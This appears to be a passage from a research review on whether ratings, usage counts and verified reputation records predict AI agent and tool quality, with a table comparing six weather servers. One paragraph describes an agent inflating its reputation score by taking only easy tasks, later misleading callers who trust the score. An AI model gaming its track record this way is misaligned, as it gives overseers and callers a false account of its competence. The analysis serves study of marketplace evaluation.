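If callers notice one error in five, a summariser that is right 55% of the time gets 91% good ratings, and one that is right 92% of the time gets 98%. These ratings are misleading even though they come from paying customers who gave their honest opinion, and collecting more of them would only make the scores look more certain.

Mittal would update a reputation only when a later check, a challenge task or a contradiction shows whether the result was correct. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) proposes recording how someone verified the work alongside the score, because checks range from quick automated ones to expert review. A planner could then give more weight to five summaries checked by a lawyer than to 500 unchecked ones. The drawback is that most jobs would add little or nothing to the record.

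Finally, *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An agent like the earlier summariser, which is right on 98% of one-way clauses but only half of mutual ones, could accept 100 one-way clauses, turn down every mutual one and score about 97%. Turning down work it does badly helps callers. The harm comes when it later accepts mutual clauses from callers who trust that score.

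Chishti recommends separate scores for different kinds of task, since competence in one doesn't reliably carry over to another. But each score is then based on fewer results. If 100 ratings are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each score is based on ten results, and a provider that is right 75% of the time has a 24% chance of getting at least nine of ten right.

### Do popular tools work better?

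There appears to be no published study that properly tests whether ratings or usage counts predict performance in today's agent and tool marketplaces. The closest evidence is a small comparison of six weather servers in *MCP-Flow* (2025). GPT-4o tried to answer 13 requests with each server and then graded the results:

| Server | Monthly calls | Successful requests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States Weather | 67,400 | 5 of 13 | One country |
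| Weather Forecast Server | 5,292 | 11 of 13 | Global |
| Weather Server | 2,849 | 3 of 13 | One country |
| Weather API Server | 2,400 | 10 of 13 | Global |
| Weather360 Server | 2,189 | 10 of 13 | Global |
| Weather Service | 1,802 | 6 of 13 | Global |

The most popular server failed on most requests, but it covers only the United States. The answers it did give received the highest average grade of the six servers, so it may be a sensible choice for American callers. Among the four global servers, the busier ones did at least as well as the quieter ones, but with only four servers, that pattern would arise by chance one time in twelve. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether popularity is useful.

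Usage figures are also hard to interpret. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that download counts for MCP servers measure installations rather than calls, and omit servers used remotely. The paper could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download data. A tool can also get more calls without being better, because models favour tools with promotional wording or an early place in the list.

ERC-8004 provides some indirect evidence about ratings. Xiong and colleagues compared the average scores of 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, and found almost no correlation (0.05). If the scores measured an agent's quality, agents that score high on one blockchain should tend to score high on the other. However, nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to compare.

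A direct test would compare marketplace ratings with independently graded task results. Much of the data may already exist, because Wu and colleagues ran thousands of marketplace agents for AgentSearchBench. They averaged only about eight runs per agent, too few to judge most agents individually but probably enough to show whether highly rated agents succeed more often as a group.
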